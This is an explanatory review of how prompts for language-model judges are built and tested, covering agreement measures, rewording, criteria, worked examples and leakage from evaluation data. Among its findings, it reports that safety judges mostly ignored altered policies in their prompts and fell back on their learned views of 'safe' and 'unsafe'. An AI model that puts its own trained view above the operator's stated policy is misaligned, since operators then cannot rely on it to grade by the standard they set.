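# Task-Specific Prompts for Language-Model Judges: Instructions, Worked Examples, Reference Answers and Leakage from Evaluation Data

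## What a judge's prompt contains and how agreement with people is measured

A language-model judge is a language model prompted to grade or compare the outputs of other models. Developers use judges because human graders are slow and expensive, and because older automatic measures, which count the words an answer shares with a reference text, work poorly on open-ended replies. The practice became common after *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-4 agreed with human experts about as often as the experts agreed with each other. It has since spread to healthcare, where *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) counted 134 studies that used a judge, 132 of which shaped its behaviour through the prompt.

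Much of that shaping is task-specific. A team that wants to grade hospital discharge summaries might write criteria for them, include a few that a doctor has already graded, or give the judge a correct version for comparison. The team hopes each addition will bring the judge's verdicts closer to those a suitable person would give. It has to test whether this happens, and it can easily overestimate the improvement by accident because the graded examples in the prompt often come from the same set as the cases later used for testing.

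### The parts of the prompt

The short prompt below is for grading answers to factual questions. Its criteria follow the guidelines that Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues wrote for people marking trivia answers in *Judging the Judges* (2024).

| Part | Text in the prompt |
|---|---|
| Instructions and criteria | Decide whether the answer is correct. It is correct if it means the same as the reference answer. Extra detail does no harm if it is true. An answer that leaves out part of what the question asks for is incorrect. |
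| Worked example | Question: In what year did the Berlin Wall fall? Answer: It came down in November 1989. Verdict: correct. |
| Question to grade | On what date did Apollo 11 land on the Moon? |
| Reference answer | 20 July 1969 |
| Candidate answer | July 1969 |
| Output format | Reply with one word, "correct" or "incorrect". |

A judge that follows these criteria should reply "incorrect", because the question asks for a date and the candidate answer leaves out the day. Without the last criterion, "correct" would be defensible, and two careful human graders might well disagree.

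The worked example and the reference answer are easy to confuse because each looks like a question with a good reply attached. The worked example uses a different question from the one being graded and includes a verdict, which shows the judge how strict to be (here, that an unrequested month is harmless). The reference answer has no verdict. It answers the question being graded, here the one about Apollo 11, and supplies a fact that the judge may not know. The same worked example can be used to grade thousands of answers, but the reference answer has to change with every question.

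Researchers label prompts by the number of worked examples in them. A zero-shot prompt has none, a one-shot prompt has one, a few-shot prompt has a handful and a many-shot prompt has dozens to hundreds. One study that Li and colleagues reviewed, on electronic medical consultations, used two examples, one where the opinions matched and one where they did not.

A judge's criteria often come directly from the instructions given to human annotators. Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, built most of their prompts for 20 datasets this way and added a line telling the model to reply with only a verdict. Some models refused or wrote explanations anyway. Bavaresco and colleagues replaced every unusable reply with a random label from the permitted set, so a judge can lose agreement through bad formatting alone.

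### One answer or two

The Apollo prompt has the judge grade a single answer. A pairwise version would show the judge two answers to the same question and ask for "A", "B" or "tie". Zheng and colleagues tried both designs and described the trade-off. Pairwise judging picks up small differences that separate scores can miss, but the number of pairs grows quickly, from 15 per question with six systems to 36 with nine. Single scores scale better, though they may shift if the judge model changes. Either kind of prompt can include a reference answer.

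In pairwise judging, the order of the answers can also change the verdict. When Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 two similar answers and then swapped their positions, it gave the same verdict in only 65% of cases. They therefore ran each comparison in both orders and counted a win only when the same answer won both times.

Fiedler (2026) explains in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that grading single answers estimates a system's accuracy, while comparing pairs estimates its win rate. The human labels have to match the judge's task. Two scores can be converted into a preference by picking the higher one, but a preference doesn't show whether either answer was good.

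### Four measures of agreement

Suppose that a judge and a human each grade the same 100 answers with the Apollo criteria.

| | Human accepts | Human rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | 76 | 14 | 90 |
| Judge rejects | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

Raw agreement is the share of answers on which the two verdicts match, here 76 + 6, or 82%. This is only two points above the 80% that a judge would reach by accepting every answer.

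Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It starts from the agreement that two graders would reach by chance if each kept their own rate of accepting but handed out verdicts blindly. The judge accepts 90% of answers and the human 80%, so both would accept 0.90 × 0.80 = 72% of the time and both would reject 0.10 × 0.20 = 2% of the time. Chance agreement is 74%. Kappa is the achieved gain over chance divided by the largest possible gain:

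kappa = (0.82 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74) ≈ 0.31

A kappa of 0 means agreement is at chance level, and 1 means it is perfect. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues, 2025) applies the conventional Landis and Koch scale to judges, and on that scale 0.31 is only "fair". The judge that accepts everything gets exactly 0. Li and colleagues cite a healthcare study that shows a milder form of the same effect, with 80% raw agreement but a kappa of 0.59 on data where one rating dominated.

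Thakur and colleagues replaced kappa in a later version of their paper with Scott's pi, which calculates chance agreement from the two graders' pooled acceptance rate. They objected that kappa counts the difference between a lenient judge and a stricter human as part of the chance baseline, when that difference is one of the things researchers want to detect. The switch changes little for the table above, where pi is about 0.29.

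Graded scores, say from 1 to 5, need other measures. Rank correlation, usually Spearman's, measures how closely the judge's ordering of the answers matches the human's; 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. Mean absolute error is the average size of the difference between their scores. If a human gives three answers 2, 3 and 5 and the judge gives them 1, 2 and 4, the rank correlation is 1 and the mean absolute error is one point, though the two never agree exactly. A judge can therefore correlate well with a human and still be consistently too harsh or too lenient, which is why Han and colleagues used correlation only as a first filter and then computed kappa.

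In *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for language models, the judges' scores on a five-point scale averaged 0.21 points below the human annotators' scores, with a mean absolute error of 0.69. Most of that error is therefore scatter in both directions, so adding 0.21 to every judge's score would not remove it.

### People as the yardstick

A task-specific prompt is supposed to make a judge reproduce the verdicts of suitable people, so human labels are the target. But people disagree with each other, and a judge's rate of agreement with them can't be interpreted without knowing how much. For example, 82% agreement would be excellent if two human graders agree with each other 80% of the time, but poor if they agree 98% of the time.

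Some judges agree with people about as often as people agree with each other, and others agree less often. In the chatbot comparisons of Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 matched human experts in 66% of cases and the experts matched each other in 63%. Leaving out ties raised the figures to 85% and 81%. The higher figures may overstate GPT-4's agreement, because the researchers also left out its verdicts that changed with the order of the answers, which they had counted as ties. On the trivia questions of Thakur and colleagues, individual human graders matched the majority verdict 98.5% of the time, with a Scott's pi of 0.96. The best judge there, Llama-3 70B, had a Scott's pi of 0.88, clearly below the human graders' score, although conventional labels would call it almost perfect agreement.

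It is good practice to report the judge's agreement with humans alongside the humans' agreement with each other. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable behaviour in AI systems, reports 86.7% agreement and a kappa of 0.71 between judge and humans, compared with 88.9% and 0.76 between humans. Han and colleagues compared 54 judges with three annotators on 1,994 answers, all graded against reference answers. The annotators' average kappa with each other was 0.801. Of the 36 judges that passed a correlation filter, 23 had a kappa within one standard deviation of the human average and four were above that range.

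Researchers often score a judge against the median of a panel's ratings but compare the result with the agreement between individual panel members. This favors the judge, because a median is less noisy than one person's ratings and so easier to match. He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, corrected for this by scoring each human rater against the median of the others. On three software-engineering benchmarks, the best judge from each original study then fell below the human baseline overall. Replacing those judges with stronger models (Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.5) brought no consistent gain.

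Measured agreement also depends on which people do the labelling. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, used 1,600 news summaries that had each been rated by three experts and five crowdworkers. The same judge's scores correlated at about 0.55 with the experts' ratings and 0.04 with the crowdworkers'. The crowdworkers predicted one another's ratings quite well, at about 0.62, so they were apparently rating something different from the experts rather than being careless. The rule for combining one panel's labels can also change the result. Li and colleagues describe a judge that agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time. A claim that a prompt raised "human agreement" is therefore incomplete without a description of the labellers and the rule for combining their votes.

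### High agreement, wrong score

Most teams run a judge to get one number for a whole system, such as the share of its answers that are correct. A judge can agree with people on most single answers and still get that number wrong. In the case above, the judge accepts 90 answers and the human accepts 80, so the system's score is 10 points too high. This happens because the judge wrongly accepts more answers than it wrongly rejects. If it had wrongly accepted nine answers and wrongly rejected nine, agreement would still be 82%, but the score would be right.

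The standard demonstration is a study by Thakur and colleagues, though its models are now old. Thirteen judges, eleven language models and two simple string-matching rules, marked nine systems' answers to 400 questions from the trivia benchmark TriviaQA. The researchers chose an easy task so that human disagreement would not obscure the result. Some judges with more than 90% raw agreement still gave a system a score more than 10 points away from the human score. For judges with a Scott's pi above 0.80, the gap was at most about 5 points.

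A judge that agrees well with people on average can still be far off on one system. Llama-3.1 70B had an average pi of 0.88, and its scores for eight of the nine systems were within 2 points of the human scores. It gave the ninth, the chat version of Llama-2 13B, a score of 64.75%, while humans gave it 56.5%.

Judges ranked systems much more accurately than they scored them. The small model Mistral 7B had a pi of only 0.66 and scored every system too high, but its ranking of the nine systems correlated at 0.98 with the human ranking, the same as GPT-4 Turbo's. A rule that only checked whether the answer contained a reference answer reached 0.99. A biased judge can therefore be good enough for finding out which system is better, provided that the bias is about the same for all of them.

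A little algebra shows where the error comes from. Sensitivity is the share of truly correct answers that the judge accepts, here 76 of 80, or 95%. Specificity is the share of incorrect answers that it rejects, here 6 of 20, or 30%. Fiedler and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, both start from the same identity:

judge's score = accuracy × sensitivity + (1 − accuracy) × (1 − specificity)

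With a true accuracy of 80% this gives 0.76 + 0.14 = 90%, as in the table. For a system with a true accuracy of 40%, the same judge gives a score of 0.38 + 0.42 = 80%, so a 40-point difference in true accuracy becomes a 10-point difference in score. This judge overrates any system whose true accuracy is below about 93% and underrates any system above it.

Raw agreement is therefore a poor basis for choosing between judges when one label is much more common than the other. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend the average of sensitivity and specificity instead, which is only 62.5% for this judge. Lee and colleagues estimate sensitivity and specificity from a human-labelled sample, then solve the identity for the true accuracy.

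The correction works only if the rates carry over from one system to another. Fiedler tested this on biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro, where judges were much better at telling right answers from wrong ones for one system than for another. Applying one system's rates to both produced a confident but wrong estimate that the better system was worse.

### Three sets of labelled cases

Human labels are scarce, and a team that tailors a judge's prompt needs them for three purposes. The team draws worked examples, such as the Berlin Wall case, from a set of labelled cases called the example pool. It compares prompts on the development set, for instance to decide whether to keep the criterion about incomplete answers. It measures the finished judge on the test set, such as the 100 answers in the kappa calculation.

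Leakage occurs when information from the test set influences the prompt before the judge's agreement with people is measured on that set. If a test case is used as a worked example or to help choose the final prompt, agreement on that set no longer shows how well the judge will do on new answers. Measuring that requires labels that played no part in building the prompt. The error from ignoring leakage ranges from negligible to large.

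## Experiments that rewrite the judge's instructions for a task

The simplest way to adapt a judge is to change only its instructions. Researchers have tested paraphrases, added detail and changed standards. In the Apollo prompt, paraphrasing "Decide whether the answer is correct" as "Is this answer right?" shouldn't change any verdict. Adding a rule about incomplete answers should settle cases that the original wording left open. Changing the standard to accept any answer with the right year should switch the verdict on "July 1969" from incorrect to correct. In practice, judges often change their verdicts after a paraphrase and fail to follow added detail or a changed standard.

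### Paraphrases with the same meaning

In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) measured how often 25 judges changed their verdicts when only the wording of the instruction changed. They took 880 items from existing datasets with human labels and gave each item to the judges under two wordings. One factuality instruction began "Is this statement factually correct?" and its partner began "Is the following statement accurate?" Both asked for YES or NO about the same statement.

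Judges sometimes give different judgments when the same prompt is repeated. The researchers therefore also sent prompts a second time unchanged, and subtracted the agreement between identical prompts from the agreement between the two wordings. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, repeated its coherence rating 99.8% of the time when the prompt stayed the same and 79.2% of the time when the wording changed, so rewording lowered its agreement by 20.6 percentage points.

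| Task | Items | What the judge decides | Average change from rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 250 | How well a summary holds together, from 1 to 5 | −18.1 points |
| Factuality | 250 | Whether a statement is accurate | −5.7 points |
| Preference | 130 | Which of two responses is better | −4.5 points |
| Relevance | 250 | Which of two passages better answers a query | −3.4 points |

These averages exclude any judge that agreed with itself less than 90% of the time on the task. Such a judge has little agreement to lose, so it can look stable even though its ratings are noisy. DeepSeek V4 Flash lost just 5.4 points on coherence after rewording, but it had repeated its own rating only 67% of the time before the rewording.

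Bellibatlu and colleagues treated a loss of 2 points as the smallest that matters in practice, a threshold they set after seeing the first judge's results. Once the analysis allowed for the tendency of models from the same company to behave alike, only the losses on coherence and factuality were clearly above the threshold. Much of the coherence loss came from the five-point scale, which gives a judge more adjacent ratings to shift between. When the researchers reduced the ratings to "high" and "low", the coherence loss fell from 18.1 points to 7.4, which was still the largest of the four.

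The experiment's main weakness is that nobody independently checked whether the paired instructions mean the same thing. The researchers had already withdrawn an earlier version of the benchmark, partly because one factuality instruction reversed the meaning of the answers and made every judge look less stable than it was.

JudgeSense measures a judge's agreement with itself without using the human labels. A judge can change many verdicts and still agree with people just as often if it corrects about as many errors as it introduces. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tried three rewordings of their own safety prompt in *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* and found that the accuracy of most judges barely changed. Wording may therefore affect individual verdicts more than overall agreement, at least on some tasks.

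A team that compares one old prompt with one new prompt can't tell whether a small gain comes from better criteria or lucky phrasing. Testing several paraphrases of each prompt would separate the two.

Some edits that look like simple rewording change a judge's verdicts. Padolsey's *LLM Judges Are Unreliable* describes tests at the Collective Intelligence Project in which the same text got an average sexism score of 1.68 on a scale from 1 to 5 and 3.17 on a scale from A to E. In another test, telling judges to avoid position bias made them favour the second answer more often, by over 5 points, though the effect differed with other answer labels. Padolsey didn't compare the verdicts with human labels, so the tests don't show which version of the prompt was closer to people's judgements.

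### More detailed criteria

G-Eval, introduced by Liu and colleagues in 2023, was an early attempt to improve on a plain grading instruction. The judge first writes a list of steps for evaluating the quality being graded, such as coherence, and then follows those steps to score each text.

*HPSS* (Wen, Ke and colleagues, 2025) compared G-Eval with the standard grading prompt of Zheng and colleagues. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, G-Eval raised the average correlation with human scores from 0.432 to 0.470 on summaries and from 0.562 to 0.615 on dialogue. But G-Eval combined 20 replies per text, while the standard prompt used one. In a separate estimate of the effect of the judge's self-written steps, with one reply per text, prompts with the steps did slightly worse on average than prompts without them.

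The extra replies could explain much of G-Eval's advantage. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada, 2025) kept the prompt fixed and compared a single GPT-4o score with the average of five. Averaging raised the correlation with human scores from 0.635 to 0.666. If the judge gives the same text a 4 on some runs and a 5 on others, the average falls between them, which a single whole-number score can't do.

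The same researchers also ran one of the clearest tests of task-specific criteria. They used BIGGEN-Bench, a benchmark that covers nine kinds of task and comes with detailed handwritten criteria, and removed the criteria from the judge's prompt. The table gives the correlation between the judge's scores and human scores when the prompt contained no reference answer.

| Judge | Without criteria | With criteria |
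|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.487 | 0.638 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 0.346 | 0.581 |

These gains are large, especially for the weaker judge. Adding criteria to a prompt that already had a reference answer also helped, but only about half as much for GPT-4o (from 0.591 to 0.666) and a little over a third as much for Llama (from 0.555 to 0.641). Criteria and reference answers apparently supply some of the same information.

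Yamauchi and colleagues found that criteria describing only scores 1 and 5 worked as well as the full version, which described every score from 1 to 5.

Wen and colleagues found a far smaller benefit on summaries, dialogue, stories and text written from data. They estimated how much each part of the prompt contributed while an automatic search varied the other parts. Human-written criteria raised correlation by roughly 0.01 compared with no criteria for both GPT-4o-mini and the open model Qwen2.5-14B, and the estimates varied by about twice that amount across datasets and the qualities judged.

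The difference between the two studies probably comes from how much of the grading standard the judge could infer without detailed criteria. BIGGEN-Bench has criteria for each question, and without them a judge may be unable to identify which aspect of the answer the human graders scored. Wen and colleagues asked about familiar qualities such as fluency and coherence, whose names already convey most of the standard. If this is right, detailed criteria help most when a task's standard is unusual and add little when the judge can already apply it.

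More detailed instructions can also reduce a judge's agreement with experts. Bavaresco and colleagues expanded a short definition of safety in a prompt for grading conversations, which they called a paraphrase even though it gave the judge more information. With the longer definition, Llama-3.1 70B's agreement with experts fell from a kappa of −0.13, already below chance, to −0.36. Agreement also fell for Llama-3.1 8B but barely changed for Mixtral 8x7B. Shorter definitions of a good translation didn't reliably improve agreement either.

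It also matters who writes the criteria, and many teams ask a language model to do it. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites an experiment by Shen and colleagues in which carelessly generated criteria lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on the benchmark JudgeBench from 55.6% to 42.9%. According to other work cited in the survey, model-written criteria tend to overemphasize surface features such as format and length and to miss unstated requirements, such as whether a plan is feasible.

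A judge can fail even on a well-written criterion. *RubricEval* (2026) tested judges on one criterion at a time in 3,486 cases of instruction following, and GPT-4o was right on only 56% of the hard cases. GPT-4o is an old model by now, but teams used it widely for this kind of judging.

*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026), the most recent test of prompt detail, compared a minimal prompt with two longer ones using ten newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3. The longer prompts added both more detailed instructions and worked examples, so the study can't isolate the effect of the instructions. The results still limit how large that effect could be on these tasks, unless the examples cancelled it out.

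The extra detail barely affected agreement on how positive or negative a sentence was. Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected measure on which 1 is perfect agreement, stayed between 0.963 and 0.964. For toxicity, alpha rose from 0.910 to 0.941. Most of that gain came from one scale, which ran from −3 to 3. Judges rated toxicity too high on it, probably because they treated zero as "neutral" instead of as the midpoint, and the detailed prompts corrected this.

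In a second task the same judges marked answers to 600 hard exam questions, with the correct answer in the prompt. More detail in the prompt hardly affected accuracy, which averaged 96.5%, but it changed the kind of mistake the judges made. Wrong acceptances made up 81.3% of their errors with the minimal prompt and 52.4% with the longest. At 96.5% accuracy, the first pattern would make a system's score about 2.2 points too high, and the second about 0.2 points. A more detailed prompt can therefore make a system's overall score more accurate without raising agreement on individual answers. The size of this benefit is uncertain because Vaugrante and Hagendorff took most of their "true" verdicts from the judges' consensus and settled only the disputed cases by hand.

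### Differences between tasks, and reasoning step by step

The gain from better instructions is often small compared with the differences between tasks. JUDGE-BENCH, a 2024 benchmark by Bavaresco and colleagues, compared 11 models with human judgments on more than 70,000 items from 20 datasets. GPT-4o's agreement with people, measured by kappa, was 0.84 on a set of ordinary instruction-following comparisons, 0.01 on medical safety and −0.24 on one set of conversations rated for safety. On graded scores, its correlation with people ranged from 0.17 on one translation dataset to 0.82 on the quality of mathematical reasoning.

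Some of the worst results had little to do with the models' ability to judge. On the medical questions, GPT-4o often gave advice or an explanation instead of a verdict. The random labels that replaced its unusable replies pulled agreement toward zero. On the safety conversations, models avoided the label "safe" in favor of "unsafe" or "unsure".

Bavaresco and colleagues also told judges to reason step by step before giving a verdict, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting. It had no consistent benefit across the benchmark. GPT-4o's average correlation with human scores rose from 0.35 to 0.45 on one set of summaries but fell from 0.78 to 0.67 on recipes.

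In later work, Yamauchi and colleagues found that reasoning raised GPT-4o's correlation from 0.422 to 0.487 when the prompt had neither criteria nor a reference answer. With criteria but still no reference answer, reasoning made almost no difference (0.641 without it and 0.638 with it). A judge with no criteria may use reasoning to work out what to look for, which is unnecessary when the prompt already specifies it. However, *RubricEval* reports that explicit reasoning improved accuracy even when judges had a specific criterion to apply.

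Many newer models reason before answering by default, so the practical choice is now how much reasoning to request. Vaugrante and Hagendorff compared low and medium reasoning settings on their exam answers and found no meaningful difference in the judges' accuracy or leniency. The judges could see the correct answer, so the task may not have required much reasoning.

### Criteria that set a different standard

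All the criteria so far were roughly those a judge might have applied anyway. A harder test is to give it different criteria. An online pharmacy, a newspaper and a children's app need different definitions of unsafe content, and each might write its own definition into the judge's prompt and assume the judge will use it.

Alloula and colleagues tested this assumption on 13 judges, three of them built specifically for safety work. Their main dataset had 779 user requests in French, Arabic, Japanese and Korean. Professional annotators had marked which sensitive topic each request touched, if any, and how severe it was. The researchers could use these annotations to work out the correct label under any policy they chose, without collecting new human labels.

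Under the ordinary policy, a request was unsafe only if it was severe, so neutral information about self-harm or sex was allowed. One altered policy defined every mention of self-harm as safe and every mention of sexual content as unsafe. Another defined any mention of a sensitive topic as unsafe, even a question about where to find help.

The judges mostly kept their original verdicts when the policies in their prompts were altered. The new policies should have changed more than 15% of the verdicts, but the judges changed only about 5% on average. Their accuracy, measured against the policy in the prompt, fell by up to 15 points.

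Removing the ordinary policy from the prompt changed accuracy by at most about 2 points, so the judges did not need the policy to get the ordinary cases right. A test of agreement under that policy alone would have produced good results without revealing that the policy's text had little effect on the judgments.

Most of the judges could follow an unusual definition when it didn't conflict with one they had already learned. The researchers made up a policy under which only ball sports were unsafe, and most judges applied it to sports texts with more than 95% accuracy. When the same policy required the judges to call harmful requests safe, Tiny Aya and the two Claude models got 15% to 45% of the cases wrong. Two of the specialised safety judges also had trouble with the sports policy.

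The researchers then removed the word "safety" and asked the judges to sort requests into "1" and "2", keeping the same topics and rules. With these neutral labels, the altered policies changed more than twice as many verdicts. This suggests that a learned association with the words "safe" and "unsafe" causes a large part of the problem. However, the neutral prompt also spelled out the rule for both classes under every topic, so the labels may not explain the whole increase.

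Changing more verdicts didn't always make the judges more accurate. Neutral labels improved accuracy in eight of ten comparisons across the datasets and altered policies. In one of the other two, judges assessed the multilingual requests together with a model's replies under the stricter policy, and balanced accuracy fell from 68.4% to 49.4%, no better than guessing. Neutral labels are worth trying, but a team would need to check them against its own labelled cases.

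Judges differed considerably in how likely they were to change their verdicts, with GPT-5.2 among the most likely and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the least. A judge that adapted to one altered policy tended to adapt to the other, but accuracy under the ordinary policy didn't predict which judges would adapt. These models date from 2024 to early 2026, and newer ones may behave differently.

Giving the same judges new facts helped more. For 194 English requests containing recent slang or references to recent events, Alloula and colleagues added a short explanation of the unfamiliar term. The judges' average F1 score, which combines the share of unsafe requests caught with the share of warnings that were correct, rose by 0.06. GPT-OSS's score rose by 0.09, while Qwen3's fell slightly. Explanations of unrelated terms had little effect. On the multilingual requests, even relevant explanations did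 not consistently help, probably because the judges could already interpret most of the regional terms.

Together, the two experiments suggest that judges use the information in a prompt when they have no strong tendency on the question, but are less likely to follow instructions that conflict with a tendency they already have. A team with an unusual policy therefore has more reason to doubt its judge than a team with a conventional policy, even if both see the same overall agreement. The evidence on changed standards comes almost entirely from safety, where developers train models hard toward a particular view. It may not apply to a house style for summaries, for example, where a model is unlikely to have such strong tendencies.

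### Gains that depend on the labelling rules

When new criteria raise agreement, the judge may have become better at recognising good answers, or it may only be reproducing how one group of annotators handled doubtful cases. A test on a single dataset can't distinguish between these explanations.

Suppose a team adds a rule to the Apollo prompt that incomplete answers are incorrect. The judge's agreement with the annotators will rise on a dataset where they rejected "July 1969" and fall on one where they accepted it. The judge has the same information about the Moon landing in both cases. For this reason, *PReMISE* (2026), a framework for checking grading criteria, treats one model with two sets of criteria as two evaluators.

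Fitting a prompt to the annotators' rules is what a team wants if it will always grade by those rules. It is a problem if the team claims that the prompt is better in general, or reuses it on data that other people labelled. The experts and crowdworkers in Narayanan's study rated the same summaries so differently that tuning a prompt to match one group's ratings could easily move the judge away from the other's.

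Some improvements carry over to other datasets. Wen and colleagues took prompts that an automatic search had chosen for grading coherence on one dataset and used them on another. A prompt chosen on summaries raised Qwen2.5-14B's correlation with human scores on stories from 0.459 to 0.516, compared with 0.538 for a prompt chosen on stories. A prompt chosen on stories raised the correlation on summaries from 0.449 to 0.505, compared with 0.559 for one chosen on summaries. The transferred prompts therefore achieved between half and three quarters of the gain from prompts chosen on the same dataset. The prompts differed in more than their criteria, but any team with two labelled datasets could repeat the comparison.

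A team with only one dataset can use the method of Alloula and colleagues. If annotators record the features behind each verdict, such as "right year, day missing", the team can change a rule, derive the new correct labels and check whether the judge's verdicts change to match. A judge that follows the rule in both versions is using its instructions. If it does well only under the original rule, its high agreement with the original labels may come from tendencies that happened to match them.

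## Experiments that add worked examples to the prompt

A worked example applies a standard to a particular case, which is sometimes easier than stating the standard. In the Apollo prompt, an example in which a person rejected an answer for leaving out the day could lead the judge to reject "July 1969", even if the prompt has no general rule about incomplete answers.

Researchers have tried prompts with from one to more than a hundred examples. In the broadest test, adding a few examples hardly changed average agreement with people, although agreement rose sharply in some cases and fell sharply in others. The effect depends largely on who labelled the examples, how many of them show a "yes" verdict and which model is the judge.

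### Consistency without better agreement

In an early test from 2023, Zheng and colleagues used a prompt with three worked examples, one in which answer A was better, one in which B was better and one tie. The judges compared two similar answers to each of the 80 questions in MT-Bench, a chatbot benchmark, in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders for 65.0% of pairs without the examples and 77.5% with them, a difference of ten pairs. Claude-v1's consistency rose from 23.8% to 63.7%. GPT-3.5's rose from 46.2% to 55.0%, but its bias toward the first answer became a bias toward the second.

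GPT-4's agreement with human experts stayed about the same when the researchers added worked examples to the prompt. The examples also made each call to the model about four times as expensive, so the researchers went back to a zero-shot prompt for their main experiments.

A judge can become more consistent without agreeing with people more often, because it may give the same wrong verdict in both orders. Suppose people prefer one answer in a pair, but the judge's choice depends on the order. The judge agrees with people in only one of the two orders, so its agreement on that pair is 50%. If worked examples make its verdict consistent, its agreement on the pair becomes either 100% or 0%. If ten such pairs become consistent and the judge settles on the answer people prefer in five of them, its agreement across the ten pairs is still 50%.

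The MT-Bench examples were unlikely to do better than that, because GPT-4 had written their verdicts, so they contained no new information about what people prefer. The consistency test also used pairs of answers from the same model, which even people sometimes couldn't tell apart. The order of the answers probably mattered less in the agreement test, which used answers from six different models.

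In *Can Many-Shot In-Context Learning Help LLMs as Evaluators?*, Song, Zheng and colleagues (2024) tested the same idea with many more worked examples, up to 128. GPT-4o rated answers to 200 school maths problems from the GSM8K benchmark on a scale from 1 to 10. GPT-4o had also written the ratings and explanations in the worked examples, using a zero-shot prompt.

The more examples the prompt contained, the more often GPT-4o repeated its own rating on a second run. Adding questions and answers without ratings had almost no effect, so the ratings themselves seem to have made its judgments more consistent. GPT-4o also compared the explanations it had written with and without examples, and it increasingly preferred those written with examples as more were added. According to the paper, consistency stopped improving at 256 and 512 examples, but GPT-4o's opinion of the explanations kept rising.

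Neither result measures agreement with people. Song and colleagues argue that fully accurate ratings are unattainable and that consistent ones may be enough. But a judge that imitates its own earlier ratings will also repeat its earlier mistakes. Maths problems have correct answers, so the researchers could have checked whether correct solutions got higher ratings.

### One agreed example for each label

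The broadest comparison with human labels is in *Aligning Black-box Language Models with Human Judgments* (2025), by van den Burg, Suzuki and colleagues. They tested three judges on 29 grading tasks, most of them from the JUDGE-BENCH collection of Bavaresco and colleagues. For each label the judge could give, they added one example on which the human annotators had agreed, so a task scored from 1 to 5 got five examples. The table shows the change, in percentage points, in how often the judge gave exactly the same label as a person.

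| Judge | Average change | Largest gain | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | +0.8 | +31.1 (fluency of summaries) | −11.7 (relevance of summaries) |
| Mixtral 8x7B | +1.1 | +46.9 (coherence of reasoning) | −56.8 (faithfulness of summaries to the source) |
| Llama-3 70B | −1.4 | +10.2 (missing steps in maths solutions) | −32.2 (faithfulness of summaries to the source) |

Claude's average improvement came entirely from the fluency task, where its agreement rose from 4.5% to 35.57%. On the other 28 tasks, its agreement fell by about 0.3 points on average. Examples for the fluency task helped other judges much less, raising Mixtral's agreement by less than 6 points and Llama's by about 2.

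Van den Burg and colleagues suggest that the longer prompts may have been harder for the models to follow. The choice of examples could also have limited the gain, because cases on which all annotators agree are usually clear ones. They show what a typical 2 or 4 looks like, but not where people draw the line between a 3 and a 4.

The researchers got much larger gains by using labelled cases outside the prompt. They compared the judge's labels with human labels on up to 100 cases, then built a table to convert the judge's labels into human ones. On a medical task, for instance, judges often chose "non-serious" where a nurse had chosen "not medical". Converting "non-serious" to "not medical" raised Claude's agreement from 5.6% to 79.9%.

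Those gains should be interpreted with caution because the measure doesn't correct for chance. On the fluency task, conversion brought all three judges to almost exactly 80%, probably because most summaries had the same human score and the table converted nearly every judge score to that one. The judges would then have a kappa close to 0. Conversion can't help a judge tell a fluent summary from a clumsy one, although it can correct for a judge using the labels differently from people.

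In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) tested worked examples on a specialised legal task. Language-model judges read passages extracted from European Court of Human Rights cases and decided whether the passages supported a finding that the state had violated someone's rights, and whether they were sufficient for that finding. A legal expert had answered the same questions for 30 documents. The few-shot prompt contained the expert's verdicts and short comments on four other documents from the set, all about the same right. The table gives each judge's kappa with the expert.

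| Judge | Sufficient, zero-shot | Sufficient, few-shot | Supportive, zero-shot | Supportive, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 27B | −0.03 | 0.20 | −0.23 | 0.15 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.12 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.13 |

Gemma improved on both questions and Llama got worse on both. With only 30 documents, any of these changes could be due to chance. The 95% interval for Llama's verdicts on sufficiency ran from 0.05 to 0.71 without examples and from 0.00 to 0.60 with them. Namazov and colleagues also tried a polished version of the expert's comments, which didn't clearly help any of the judges.

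### Who labelled the examples

Translation grading is a good field for studying worked examples because few-shot prompts have been standard there for years. GEMBA-MQM, a well-known method from 2023, asks a model to find and classify the errors in a translation. Its prompt, which *Same evaluation, more tokens* (2025) reprints in adapted form, contains three fixed examples, including one that marks a repeated phrase in a Czech translation. AutoMQM, also from 2023, originally used a few examples in its prompt too. The variant in *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025) instead uses a model trained on several years of translations in which people had marked the errors.

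In *Beyond Prompts*, Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues (2026) tested what makes worked examples useful. They had GPT-5.2 mark the wrong words in 600 English–Russian translations that professional linguists had already marked. They measured agreement with an F1 score, which combines the share of linguist-marked errors that the judge found with the share of the judge's marks that matched the linguists'. GPT-5.2 scored 39.3 with detailed instructions and no full worked examples, while one linguist scored 45.5 against two others.

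The researchers then added examples from three sources and found that poorly labelled examples can be worse than none. Examples marked by ordinary annotators in a public evaluation campaign lowered the average score to 37.0, and the score fell in all three runs. Examples marked by a single expert made little difference. The score improved reliably only with examples that several experts had marked together, settling their disagreements.

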